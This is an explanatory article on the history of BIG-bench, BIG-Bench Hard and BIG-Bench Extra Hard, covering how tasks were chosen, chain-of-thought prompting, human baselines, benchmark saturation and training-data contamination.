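# BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard: how long a difficult test for language models lasted

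## What BIG-bench was built to measure

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 450 researchers published it in June 2022. They wanted to see what existing models could do and predict from that what later ones would do, so they needed tasks that were still too hard. Many of the tasks did not stay hard for long. Four months later, a smaller group picked out the 23 on which models still trailed the average human rater, and in 2025 researchers replaced those 23 with harder ones. BIG-bench is a useful test case because anyone who builds an AI benchmark has to guess how long it will stay difficult.

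### Benchmarks, prompts and human scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, so a model with a good score on mathematics problems counts as good at mathematics. That inference can fail if, for example, the answer key contains mistakes or the questions appeared in the model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination.

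Researchers run BIG-bench with few-shot prompting. They write a few solved examples into the text the model receives, add a new question of the same kind and let the model continue. A three-shot prompt for addition might contain "23 + 41 = 64" and two more sums with their answers, then "37 + 25 =". The examples show what kind of answer the task requires, but the researchers don't retrain the model. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot prompting. Teams competing on older benchmarks usually fine-tuned their systems, training them further on examples of the task being tested.

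A raw score also needs a reference point. One is chance, which is 25 per cent on questions with four options. The other usual one is human performance, which varies with whether organisers recruit crowd workers or experts, and whether they report the average person's score, the score of a majority vote or the best individual's score. The top of the scale can mislead too. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a perfect model loses marks where the answer key is wrong.

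### The short lives of GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2022, the builders of language benchmarks had good reason to expect that models would quickly outgrow a new test. GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and average performance at launch was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that the best system had reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019, only 3.2 points below the human average of 87.1. Nangia and Bowman measured that average by giving non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, and they called it conservative. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that scores on GLUE had passed the level of non-expert humans little more than a year after GLUE's introduction, and offered a harder suite in its place.

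Language models took about nineteen months to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE. The benchmark launched in May 2019, and *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft system scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, against 89.8 for humans. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that this was an average over the whole suite. The same system still trailed people by 76.4 to 80.0 on WiC, a task about the meanings of words in context.

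The human baseline for SuperGLUE was open to question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the organisers had measured it. On most tasks, people answered only 100 questions, as little as 3 per cent of the test set, while systems answered the whole set. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others. The human score on most tasks came from a majority vote of several people, but on WiC it was an average of individual scores.

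The systems that beat these baselines had also been fine-tuned for the tasks. On COPA, a SuperGLUE test of everyday cause and effect, people scored 100 and the best fine-tuned system scored 99.4, but ChatGPT scored 58.0 with no examples in the prompt. SuperGLUE was no longer much use for ranking the leading fine-tuned systems, even though a general-purpose chatbot still did badly on parts of it.

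This history was not unusual. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision and found that scores on a large fraction of them quickly trended towards a ceiling. Of the 1,079 score histories long enough to classify, 378 climbed early and then flattened, 460 kept growing and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. Scores can also flatten because methods stall or researchers lose interest, so a plateau does not prove that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. But when scores are close to the ceiling, the benchmark tends to become saturated in the practical sense, meaning researchers can no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

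### Collecting the tasks

Work on BIG-bench began in 2020. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research expected language models to have transformative effects but could not say which, so they asked other researchers to submit difficult and varied tasks. The name refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game", in which a computer tries to answer questions convincingly enough to pass for a person.

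Some of BIG-bench's tasks came through the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, held in 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Participants contributed tasks instead of the usual papers. The organisers asked for tasks that measured "uniquely human or particularly challenging capabilities", and teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run them on models with tens of thousands to hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One motive was to let researchers who could never afford to train a giant model help decide what to test it on.

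BIG-bench contained 204 tasks at publication. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) gives the exact number of authors in its title, and Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) rounds it to 450.

The organisers selected tasks by ten criteria. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists three of them: a task had to make sense to humans, be unsolved by current models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". Language models train on huge quantities of web text, so without the last rule they might recite an answer that somebody had already posted. Synced words the difficulty rule more weakly, as tasks "not fully solvable by current models", which allows tasks on which models were already doing fairly well. The first results included some tasks of this kind.

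The tasks vary widely. In one, the model must find the single winning move in a chess position given as text. In another, it plays a role in a mock courtroom trial. In the best-known task, it must name a film from a string of emojis. Google's model PaLM picked *WALL-E* from a multiple-choice list when shown a robot, a cockroach, a seedling and a globe, according to Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion parameter language model that outperforms GPT-3* (2022). On a different string, without a list, the simplest models produced nonsense about "a man who is a man", mid-sized ones suggested *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

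BIG-bench scores tasks in two ways. In the simpler one, a file pairs each input with a target answer, and the software compares the model's output with the target. Other tasks are small Python programs that can examine the text a model generates or calculate the probability the model assigns to a given answer.

### The first results

For the first evaluation, the organisers ran the tasks on several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, of PaLM and of BIG-G, a family of models that Google based on its earlier LaMDA. They also gave the tasks to a team of human raters, who could search the internet. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that no model of any size beat the best human rater on any task. Larger models generally did better, though the gains could be slow. On multiple-choice tasks with three examples in the prompt, BIG-G's average rose from nearly 33 per cent with a few million parameters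 to around 42 per cent with more than a hundred billion, over ten thousand times as many.

BIG-bench looks likely to last for years if models are compared only with the best human rater, but much less so if they are compared with the average one. For example, on a multiple-choice task about Hindu mythology, where chance is 25 per cent, the average rater scored about 61 per cent, the best model in the evaluation about 76 and the best rater 100. The model therefore beat the average rater by about 15 points but was still about 24 points behind the best.

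DeepMind had already published higher scores on the task. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported 80.0 per cent for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, and 91.4 per cent for its successor, Chinchilla. DeepMind used its own test procedure, so differences of a few points from the June 2022 evaluation may mean little. The last column of the table gives each score minus chance, divided by the 75 points between chance and a perfect score.

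| Who or what answered | Score | Distance covered from chance to perfect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% | *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* |
| Average human rater | about 61% | 48% | *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* |
| Best model, June 2022 evaluation | about 76% | 68% | *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* |
| Gopher, December 2021 | 80.0% | 73% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
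| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 91.4% | 89% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Best human rater | 100% | 100% | *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* |

So the date on which a task counts as beaten also depends on the choice of baseline. Models had beaten the average rater on this task by December 2021, half a year before the benchmark was published, but they had still not beaten the best rater at publication.

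Neither standard is obviously right. The raters could use a search engine, so their average of 61 per cent probably reflects effort as well as knowledge. The best rater's score shows that the answers could be found, but that rater may have known the subject well, and few people would call a model subhuman for losing to a specialist. The gap can be far wider than on the mythology task. MMLU is a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, lists MMLU scores of 34.5 per cent for the average crowd worker and an estimated 89.8 per cent for experts. Gopher scored 60.0 per cent, far above the average crowd worker but nearly 30 points below the experts.

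The mythology task also fits poorly with the rule about memorising the internet, because stored web text should help a model answer questions about religious stories. Gopher's results are consistent with this, since its gains over earlier models were larger and more consistent on knowledge-intensive tests than on reasoning-heavy ones. Chinchilla scored 91.4 per cent on mythology but only 32.0 per cent on temporal sequences, a BIG-bench task that asks when during a day somebody could have visited a place.

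On 4 April 2022, two months before the BIG-bench paper, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters and was given five examples in the prompt, did better on BIG-bench tasks than the average of the people who had attempted them. The comparison covered 58 tasks on which Google could also compare PaLM with Gopher and Chinchilla.

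Synced, by contrast, reported in its summary of the June paper that aggregate model performance was below human performance. This is compatible with PaLM's result, which covers only 58 of the 204 tasks and is an average that can hide many failures. The Decoder's *Google explores emergent abilities in large AI models* relayed researchers' view that dozens of BIG-bench tasks, including chess and advanced mathematics, were still unsolved by any large language model. PaLM's result does show that at least some of BIG-bench was within reach of the models of early 2022.

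### How long it was meant to last

BIG-bench's stated aim was to probe language models and extrapolate "their future capabilities", a phrase that *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) quotes from the BIG-bench paper before trying to predict BIG-bench scores. The preference for unsolved tasks follows from that aim, since a task that models have already mastered cannot show further progress. Neither the workshop's call for tasks nor Synced's summary of the paper gives a number of years for which the benchmark was expected to stay useful.

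Extrapolation is also why the organisers tested so many sizes of model. They could plot each task's score against size and extend the curve. Quanta Magazine reported that the curve was smooth on most tasks, as extrapolation requires. On about 5 per cent of tasks, however, scores jumped at some threshold, and the organisers called these jumps breakthroughs. For example, models with a few million parameters could not do three-digit addition, but accuracy in some models rose sharply at tens of billions. Some of these jumps depended on the form of the question. When Dyer and his colleagues turned the emoji task into multiple choice, Quanta Magazine noted, scores rose more gradually.

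Chinchilla's results, published before the BIG-bench paper, posed a more serious problem for forecasts based on model size alone. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and DeepMind trained both models with the same amount of computation. The main difference in training was that Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. Across 62 BIG-bench tasks it averaged 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4, and it did worse on only four of them. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that more training text raises the risk of contamination, although they considered BIG-bench less exposed to it than tests of plain text prediction. Even allowing for some contamination, a forecast based on parameter count would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

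The organisers called BIG-bench a "living benchmark" and planned to keep accepting new tasks after peer review, so that the collection could grow as models improved. Google's PaLM announcement in April 2022 described more than 150 tasks, and by June there were 204. New tasks can keep the benchmark difficult, but they also change what an average score means. Two BIG-bench scores from the spring and summer of 2022 could be based on different sets of tasks.

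## BIG-Bench Hard and chain-of-thought prompting

Google's largest PaLM model beat the average human rater on 65 per cent of BIG-bench tasks, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022). In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Google Research and Stanford University picked 23 of the remaining tasks and named the set BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They tested three families of models on it with two kinds of prompt, to find out whether language models were incapable of these tasks or researchers had been prompting the models badly.

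### Choosing the 23 tasks

Most of the selection rules were unrelated to difficulty. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or answers that software could not mark as multiple choice or by exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater. *Big-Bench Hard*, an unsigned wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, gives the number of tasks left at each stage and lists a final step in which the team removed 13 tasks by hand.

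| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| (All tasks considered) | | 209 |
| More than three subtasks | 22 | 187 |
| Fewer than 103 examples | 57 | 130 |
| No human score | 45 | 85 |
| No simple scoring | 7 | 78 |
| Best reported model beat the average rater | 42 | 36 |
| Judged unsuitable on inspection | 13 | 23 |

The practical rules removed 131 tasks, three times as many as the comparison with people. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), another team used similar rules only to get a "clean and tractable subset" of BIG-bench, and its minimum of 150 examples alone excluded the emoji-film task. BBH does not measure how hard the tasks without human scores or simple answers were.

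The 13 tasks removed by hand matter more for interpreting the results, because models had scored below people on those too. Some required specialised knowledge or very long solutions, and others were ambiguous. One of the 13 was tracking the state of a chess game. BBH is therefore a selection of hard tasks that looked suitable for step-by-step reasoning, and it leaves out some of the hardest tasks in BIG-bench.

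*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) classes 12 of the 23 tasks as language tasks and 11 as algorithmic. The language tasks include spotting which of two sentences is sarcastic and classifying the error in a translation from German. The algorithmic tasks include sorting words and working out whether walking directions lead back to the start. Two of the algorithmic tasks each come in versions with three, five and seven objects, so some papers, such as *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025), count 27 tasks.

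### One question, two prompts

In answer-only prompting, each solved example gives a question and its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), adds the intermediate steps between the two. The model then tends to write out its own steps before answering a new question. For BBH, Suzgun and colleagues wrote three such examples per task by hand and began the reasoning in each with "Let's think step by step".

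One BBH task, Tracking Shuffled Objects, shows the difference chain-of-thought prompting makes. *Tree of Problems* (2024) contains a version in which three people swap books. Alice starts with *Ulysses*, Bob with *Frankenstein* and Claire with *Lolita*. Claire and Bob swap, then Bob and Alice, then Claire and Bob again. Suppose the question is which book Bob has at the end.

With an answer-only prompt, the model gives a title straight away. It has to work out the effect of all three swaps before it writes anything. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it first writes down who has which book after each swap:

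| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *Ulysses* | *Frankenstein* | *Lolita* |
| Claire and Bob swap | *Ulysses* | *Lolita* | *Frankenstein* |
| Bob and Alice swap | *Lolita* | *Ulysses* | *Frankenstein* |
| Claire and Bob swap | *Lolita* | *Frankenstein* | *Ulysses* |

Bob ends up with *Frankenstein*. A language model generates text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written a line of the table, it can refer back to that line and needs to make only one more swap. Longer problems need more lines, so the model does more computation on them.

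In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model on all three sizes of the task. It scored 25 per cent with answer-only prompts, hardly better than the 23 per cent expected from guessing, and 72 per cent with chain-of-thought prompts, above the average human rater's 65 per cent.

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which feature of the written steps was responsible. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, and varied the prompts for PaLM and an older Google model, LaMDA:

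- When the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, they did about as well as with no steps. Extra computation alone was therefore not enough.
- When the steps came after the answer, the result was again about the same, so the benefit did not come merely from prompting the models to recall relevant knowledge.
- When the models wrote only an equation before answering, they gained little on GSM8K, although this did help on problems with one or two steps.

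The words in the steps therefore seem to help the model answer correctly. Wei and colleagues also read LaMDA's reasoning for 50 correct answers and found it sound in 48 cases. In the other two, the model had reached the right answer by coincidence.

### The October 2022 results

Suzgun and colleagues tested three model families, each in several sizes: PaLM; InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions; and Codex, which OpenAI trained heavily on computer code. Most tasks had 250 questions. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the 23 tasks. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family.

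| | Average, answer-only | Average, chain-of-thought | Tasks above the average rater, answer-only | Tasks above the average rater, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 52.3% | 65.2% | 6 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| InstructGPT | 51.8% | 68.4% | 4 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Codex | 56.6% | 73.9% | 5 of 23 | 17 of 23 |

The average human rater scored 67.7 per cent across the tasks, and the best human scores on each task averaged 94.4 per cent. These figures and the model averages come from systems-analysis.ru, a weak source by itself, but Synced reports the same counts of 10, 15 and 17 tasks, and Li and colleagues give human scores of 68 and 95.

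Codex matched or beat the average human rater on 17 tasks and trailed on the other six. Its overall score was about 6 points above the average rater's but more than 20 below that of the best raters, so BBH could still measure substantial further progress.

The gains came mostly from the algorithmic tasks, where written steps can keep track of intermediate results. Codex's average rose from 45.9 to 74.4 per cent on those 11 tasks and from 66.4 to 73.5 on the language tasks. It gained 60.4 points on Tracking Shuffled Objects and 46.0 on Navigate, the walking-directions task. Written reasoning failed to help, or even hurt, on tasks such as Snarks and Ruin Names, which involve getting a joke and so have no obvious intermediate steps. Snarks is about sarcasm, and Ruin Names is about finding the funniest misspelling of a film or band name.

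Matching human raters also means less on some tasks than on others. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, the average rater scored only 10 per cent and the best rater 25, according to Li and colleagues. A typical question is ((-3 + 5 × 8 × -4) - (9 - 8 × -7)), and most adults could find the answer, -228, with a calculator. The raters worked for limited periods, which may explain their low scores. With chain-of-thought prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 48 per cent, so it beat the best rater while getting more than half the questions wrong.

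### How much of the difficulty was in the prompt

Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks on which models had failed with answer-only prompts. If the same models could succeed with a different prompt, part of the difficulty came from the original prompt. The best evidence is the comparison within each model. Codex outscored the average human rater on 5 tasks with answer-only prompts and on 17 with chain-of-thought prompts, though the questions were the same.

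The answer-only results are an important control because the selection rule kept only tasks on which earlier models had not passed the average rater. Comparing 17 of the 23 tasks with zero would therefore exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Some of the rise came from newer models, since the earlier evaluation had not included Codex or InstructGPT. PaLM's six tasks are harder to explain, because that evaluation did include PaLM. The question format may have mattered, since Suzgun and colleagues listed all the answer options in the prompt and had the model write its choice, whereas some other test procedures calculate the probability of each option separately. Chance probably contributed too, because tasks selected for low scores tend to look somewhat easier when researchers test them again.

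Chain-of-thought prompting helped both Codex and text-davinci-003. In Li and colleagues' per-task results, text-davinci-003 scored higher than the average human rater on 6 tasks with answer-only prompts and on 15 with chain-of-thought prompts. Its average score rose from 55 to 72 per cent.

A language model had arguably outperformed humans on one of the 23 tasks before BBH existed. Wei and colleagues reported that PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting scored 95.4 per cent on Sports Understanding, a task about whether statements such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass" are plausible, compared with 84 per cent for an unaided sports enthusiast. The task still qualified for BBH because the selection rule was based only on results from the original BIG-bench evaluation.

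Scores also depended on a model's size and training. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that a small amount of additional training, without any change of prompt, raised PaLM's answer-only score from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent on Navigate and from 54.2 to 59.9 on Hyperbaton, a task about the order of adjectives. These scores were still below the average raters' 82 and 75.

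The results also don't show that prompting would have solved most of the hard tasks in BIG-bench. Models trailed the average rater on 36 usable tasks, 13 of which were then removed by hand. If Codex had failed on all 13, its 17 successes would be slightly less than half of the 36.

The experiment showed that forecasts based on a fixed prompt can underestimate how well models will later score. On Tracking Shuffled Objects and a few other tasks, answer-only scores stayed close to chance as models grew, but chain-of-thought scores rose sharply in the largest models. Anyone extending the answer-only curve in June 2022 would have expected these tasks to stay difficult for a long time. Wei and colleagues concluded more generally that standard prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do.

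Chain-of-thought prompts also changed what a BBH score meant. The benchmark was called "Hard" because models had failed its tasks under answer-only prompting. Cohen and Cohen note that researchers usually test new models on BBH with the chain-of-thought examples that come with it, so most later scores come from the kind of prompt that made the benchmark easier.

### Examples with invalid reasoning

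Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the examples work by teaching the model how to reason about each task. To do this, they made the reasoning in the examples wrong. Earlier experiments had found that invalid reasoning worked almost as well as valid reasoning, but critics objected that those experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues used BBH, which has 23 harder ones.

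Schaeffer and colleagues compared three prompts on every BBH task, with roughly 200 to 250 questions per task. One was answer-only, one contained three examples with valid reasoning, and one contained three examples that reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning. In one invalid example, a logic expression containing "not not True" becomes "not True" because "English does not permit multiple negatives". In another, today is 11/12/2018 because tomorrow is 11/12/2019. The researchers wrote each invalid example once and did not try to improve its performance. They could afford to test only one model and chose Codex, which had done best in the original experiment.

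Prompts with valid reasoning produced the highest average accuracy, but prompts with invalid reasoning were only slightly less accurate and clearly beat answer-only prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues show these averages in a chart without giving exact figures. No prompt was best on every task.

They also found mistakes in the original BBH prompts. One arithmetic example mistakenly changes -41 to -61 and then gives -61 × -3 as 123, which is the right answer to the original problem but not to that multiplication. An example for Navigate gives the wrong coordinates, and one for a task about liars misspells a name. Suzgun and colleagues, whose October 2022 results came from these prompts, confirmed all three errors and accepted the corrections.

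If examples with bad logic produce most of the gain, Codex cannot have learned the logic from them. More likely, it could already carry out many of these procedures, and the examples mainly prompted it to write out the steps before answering. This strengthens the case that scores from answer-only prompts understated what the models could do.

Although Schaeffer and colleagues gave Codex examples with invalid steps, it may have written valid ones in response, and its reasoning may still have affected its answers. The altered examples also kept much useful material. The one about "not not True" still begins with the correct rules for brackets and the order of operations, and still simplifies the expression bit by bit.

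*A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that mistakes in the examples can matter. It analyses a very simple version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Each example in the prompt contains an input x, an intermediate value z calculated from x, and a final answer y, which is z plus random noise. The paper proves that additional random errors in y have a negligible effect on the model's predictions when the prompt contains many examples, but that errors in x or z do more damage. This result concerns numerical noise in a toy model, so it does not contradict the finding about Codex.

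Cui and colleagues also tested full-sized language models on four BBH tasks. They added a wrong solution to each example, labelled it as wrong, explained the mistake and then gave the correct solution. On the seven-object version of Tracking Shuffled Objects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 56.5 to 61.2 per cent. Without the explanations, the score rose only to 57.6 per cent, which suggests that the model used some of the examples' content as well as copying their format.

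## Scores above 90 per cent and a harder replacement

BBH was difficult for the best models for less than two years. In October 2022, Codex scored 73.9 per cent with chain-of-thought prompts. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported 93.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was about a point below the stricter of the two human baselines, the best human raters' average of 94.4 per cent across the tasks.

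### BBH scores from 2022 to 2025

| Date | Model | Developer | Prompt | BBH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Codex | OpenAI | Three chain-of-thought examples | 73.9% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Three chain-of-thought examples | 86.8% |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 400B, early version | Meta | Three chain-of-thought examples | 85.3% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Three chain-of-thought examples | 89.2% |
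| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Three chain-of-thought examples | 93.1% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | Three chain-of-thought examples | 93.2% |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Google | No examples | 87.6% |

Suzgun and colleagues measured the Codex score. Anthropic copied the Gemini and Llama scores from Google's and Meta's publications. The Llama score is for a version that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The table has no entry for 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March but left BIG-bench out of its results because parts of the benchmark had ended up in the model's training data.

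Small models improved just as quickly. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, scored 73.7 per cent, almost the same as Codex. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 86.6 per cent in October 2024, matching Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model seven months earlier. Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download, beat Codex by almost 14 points without any solved examples in the prompt, based on its score in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

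The clearest sign that BBH could no longer tell the best models apart is the upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* compares the two versions on a range of tests:

| Test | June 2024 version | October 2024 version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 33.4% | 49.0% | 15.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 71.1% | 78.3% | 7.2 |
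| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 9.6% | 16.0% | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 65.0% | 5.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples) | 90.4% | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| BBH | 93.1% | 93.2% | 0.1 |

Anyone who had only the BBH scores would have concluded that the upgrade did not improve the model's reasoning. Even with BBH's more than 6,000 questions, a score of 93 per cent has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so a gain of 0.1 is indistinguishable from no gain. MMLU, the other test on which the model already scored above 90 per cent, did not show the improvement either.

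BBH was still useful for comparing small models. *T5Gemma 2*, a Google paper from December 2025, reports results for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They scored 10.0, 36.3 and 71.7 per cent on BBH. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which Google DeepMind had built to replace it, they scored 1.7, 7.2 and 8.7 per cent. BBH separates the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter models far better than BBEH does.

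### Why the questions became easy

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues introduced the replacement in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) because the leading models had near-perfect scores on many BBH tasks. They also examined which features of the questions had let scores rise so far.

Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers. Kearns lists the number of options for 16 of the tasks, and his two-answer tasks include Navigate, Snarks, Hyperbaton and Sports Understanding. On such a task, a model that can solve half the questions and guesses the rest will score about 75 per cent. A model that guessed on all eight tasks and got everything else wrong would still score about 17 per cent overall. Guessing raises the lowest scores but can't produce a score of 93 per cent, so the rapid rise to the top of the scale needs another explanation.

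A more likely explanation is that the questions are short and simple. They average about 700 characters, little more than a hundred words, and most need only a few steps of reasoning. The number of steps matters because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes will solve 95 per cent of problems with five steps but only 37 per cent of problems with a hundred. On a test made of five-step problems, making such a model more reliable can raise its score by at most five percentage points.

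Some tasks also have shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, the model reads drawing instructions written as text and has to name the shape they produce. The letter L, followed by a pair of coordinates, means "draw a straight line to this point". In this task, a drawing with three L commands is always a triangle, although three lines could also form an open zigzag. A model can therefore get these questions right by counting the letter L and ignoring the coordinates, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can picture a shape, the ability the task is supposed to test.

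BBH had all of these weaknesses in 2022, when models still scored below the average human rater on the same questions. Because of them, few of its questions would stay hard once models could reliably carry out a short chain of reasoning.

### BIG-bench in the training data

Contamination may have raised BBH scores too. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set" and that it had excluded the benchmark from its reported results. It did not specify which portions, and they may have included BBH questions, so any BBH score for GPT-4 is open to doubt.

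OpenAI dropped BIG-bench entirely but still reported results for the other contaminated tests. When it found that GPT-4 had seen some questions from a school or professional exam during training, it ran the exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set, and marked the GSM8K result to show this.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a model has seen test questions in training. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes that developers of the best models keep their training data secret, so researchers can't search it. They can prompt a model to reproduce a benchmark, and ChatGPT generated portions of several popular ones. But this only detects text that the model has memorised closely enough to repeat, and a model might have benefited from seeing a question it can't recite.

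It is unclear how much of the rise from 73.9 to 93 per cent came from contamination. Gemma 3 27B scored 87.6 per cent on BBH and only 19.3 per cent on BBEH, but this does not show that it had memorised the older test, because the BBEH questions are much harder and an uncontaminated model would also have done worse on them. A fairer check would be to write new questions at the old level of difficulty. A program could easily generate these for algorithmic tasks such as sorting words, but they would be harder to produce for tasks about sarcasm or film titles.

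### Building BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BBEH replaces each of the 23 tasks in BBH with a harder one that tests a similar skill. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), the skills include deduction over many steps, tracking objects and times through long passages, and learning new rules from examples. Every task has 200 questions except the one on ambiguous pronouns, which has 120, for a total of 4,520.

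Kazemi and colleagues used two existing models as references, rather than their own judgement, to decide whether a task was difficult enough. They tried a draft of each task on both models and kept making it harder until both scored below 70 per cent. The limit applied to each task separately, so no easy task could raise the overall score as the easiest BBH tasks had done.

The first attempt at a harder version of Boolean Expressions failed. In the BBH version, the model has to work out whether an expression such as "not True or (False and True)" is true or false. The first attempt made the expressions longer, since a person would need more steps and make more mistakes. But these expressions are also valid Python code, so the model wrote them out as code and got the answer regardless of their length.

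So the builders replaced some of the Trues and Falses with statements that the model has to judge, such as a claim about which city is a country's capital or which of two sums is larger. Each statement is easy to judge alone, but the expression is no longer a line of Python, and the model has to judge every statement before it can do the logic. Making a question long and tedious for a person may not make it harder for a model that can write programs. The builders discovered this only because they were testing drafts on real models.

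Revising a task until two particular models fail makes it somewhat harder for those models, and for others with the same weaknesses, than for models in general. A new model that is no better overall could score higher simply because nobody designed the questions around its mistakes. The first BBEH scores therefore probably make the benchmark look slightly harder than it is.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes BBEH as a benchmark that "aggregates several reasoning tasks" from earlier publications, including two datasets of cartoon captions and one of puzzles about board games. Some of its material was therefore public before 2025, so BBEH carried some risk of contamination from the start.

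### Two averages for the same results

Overall BBEH scores are easy to misread because researchers calculate them in two ways. The micro average is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Because nearly every task has the same number of questions, it is close to the ordinary average of the 23 task scores. The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, and a very low score on any task pulls it down sharply.

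If a model scores 90 per cent on one of two equally large tasks and 10 per cent on the other, its micro average is 50 per cent, but its harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), which is 18 per cent. The next table shows what happens when the model changes.

| Score on task A | Score on task B | Micro average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 55% | 18.2% |
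| 90% | 20% | 55% | 32.7% |

Raising the weak task's score by ten points nearly doubles the harmonic mean, but the same gain on the strong task barely changes it. A zero on any task would make the mean zero, so BBEH uses an adjusted version that avoids this.

The two averages differ widely in the *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* results. The models include both general-purpose models and reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Reasoning models do this by default, whereas Suzgun and colleagues had to ask for written reasoning in the prompt in 2022.

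| Model | Harmonic mean | Micro average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.9% | 18.8% |
| Best general-purpose model | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 6.8% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini, high setting (reasoning) | 44.8% | 54.2% |

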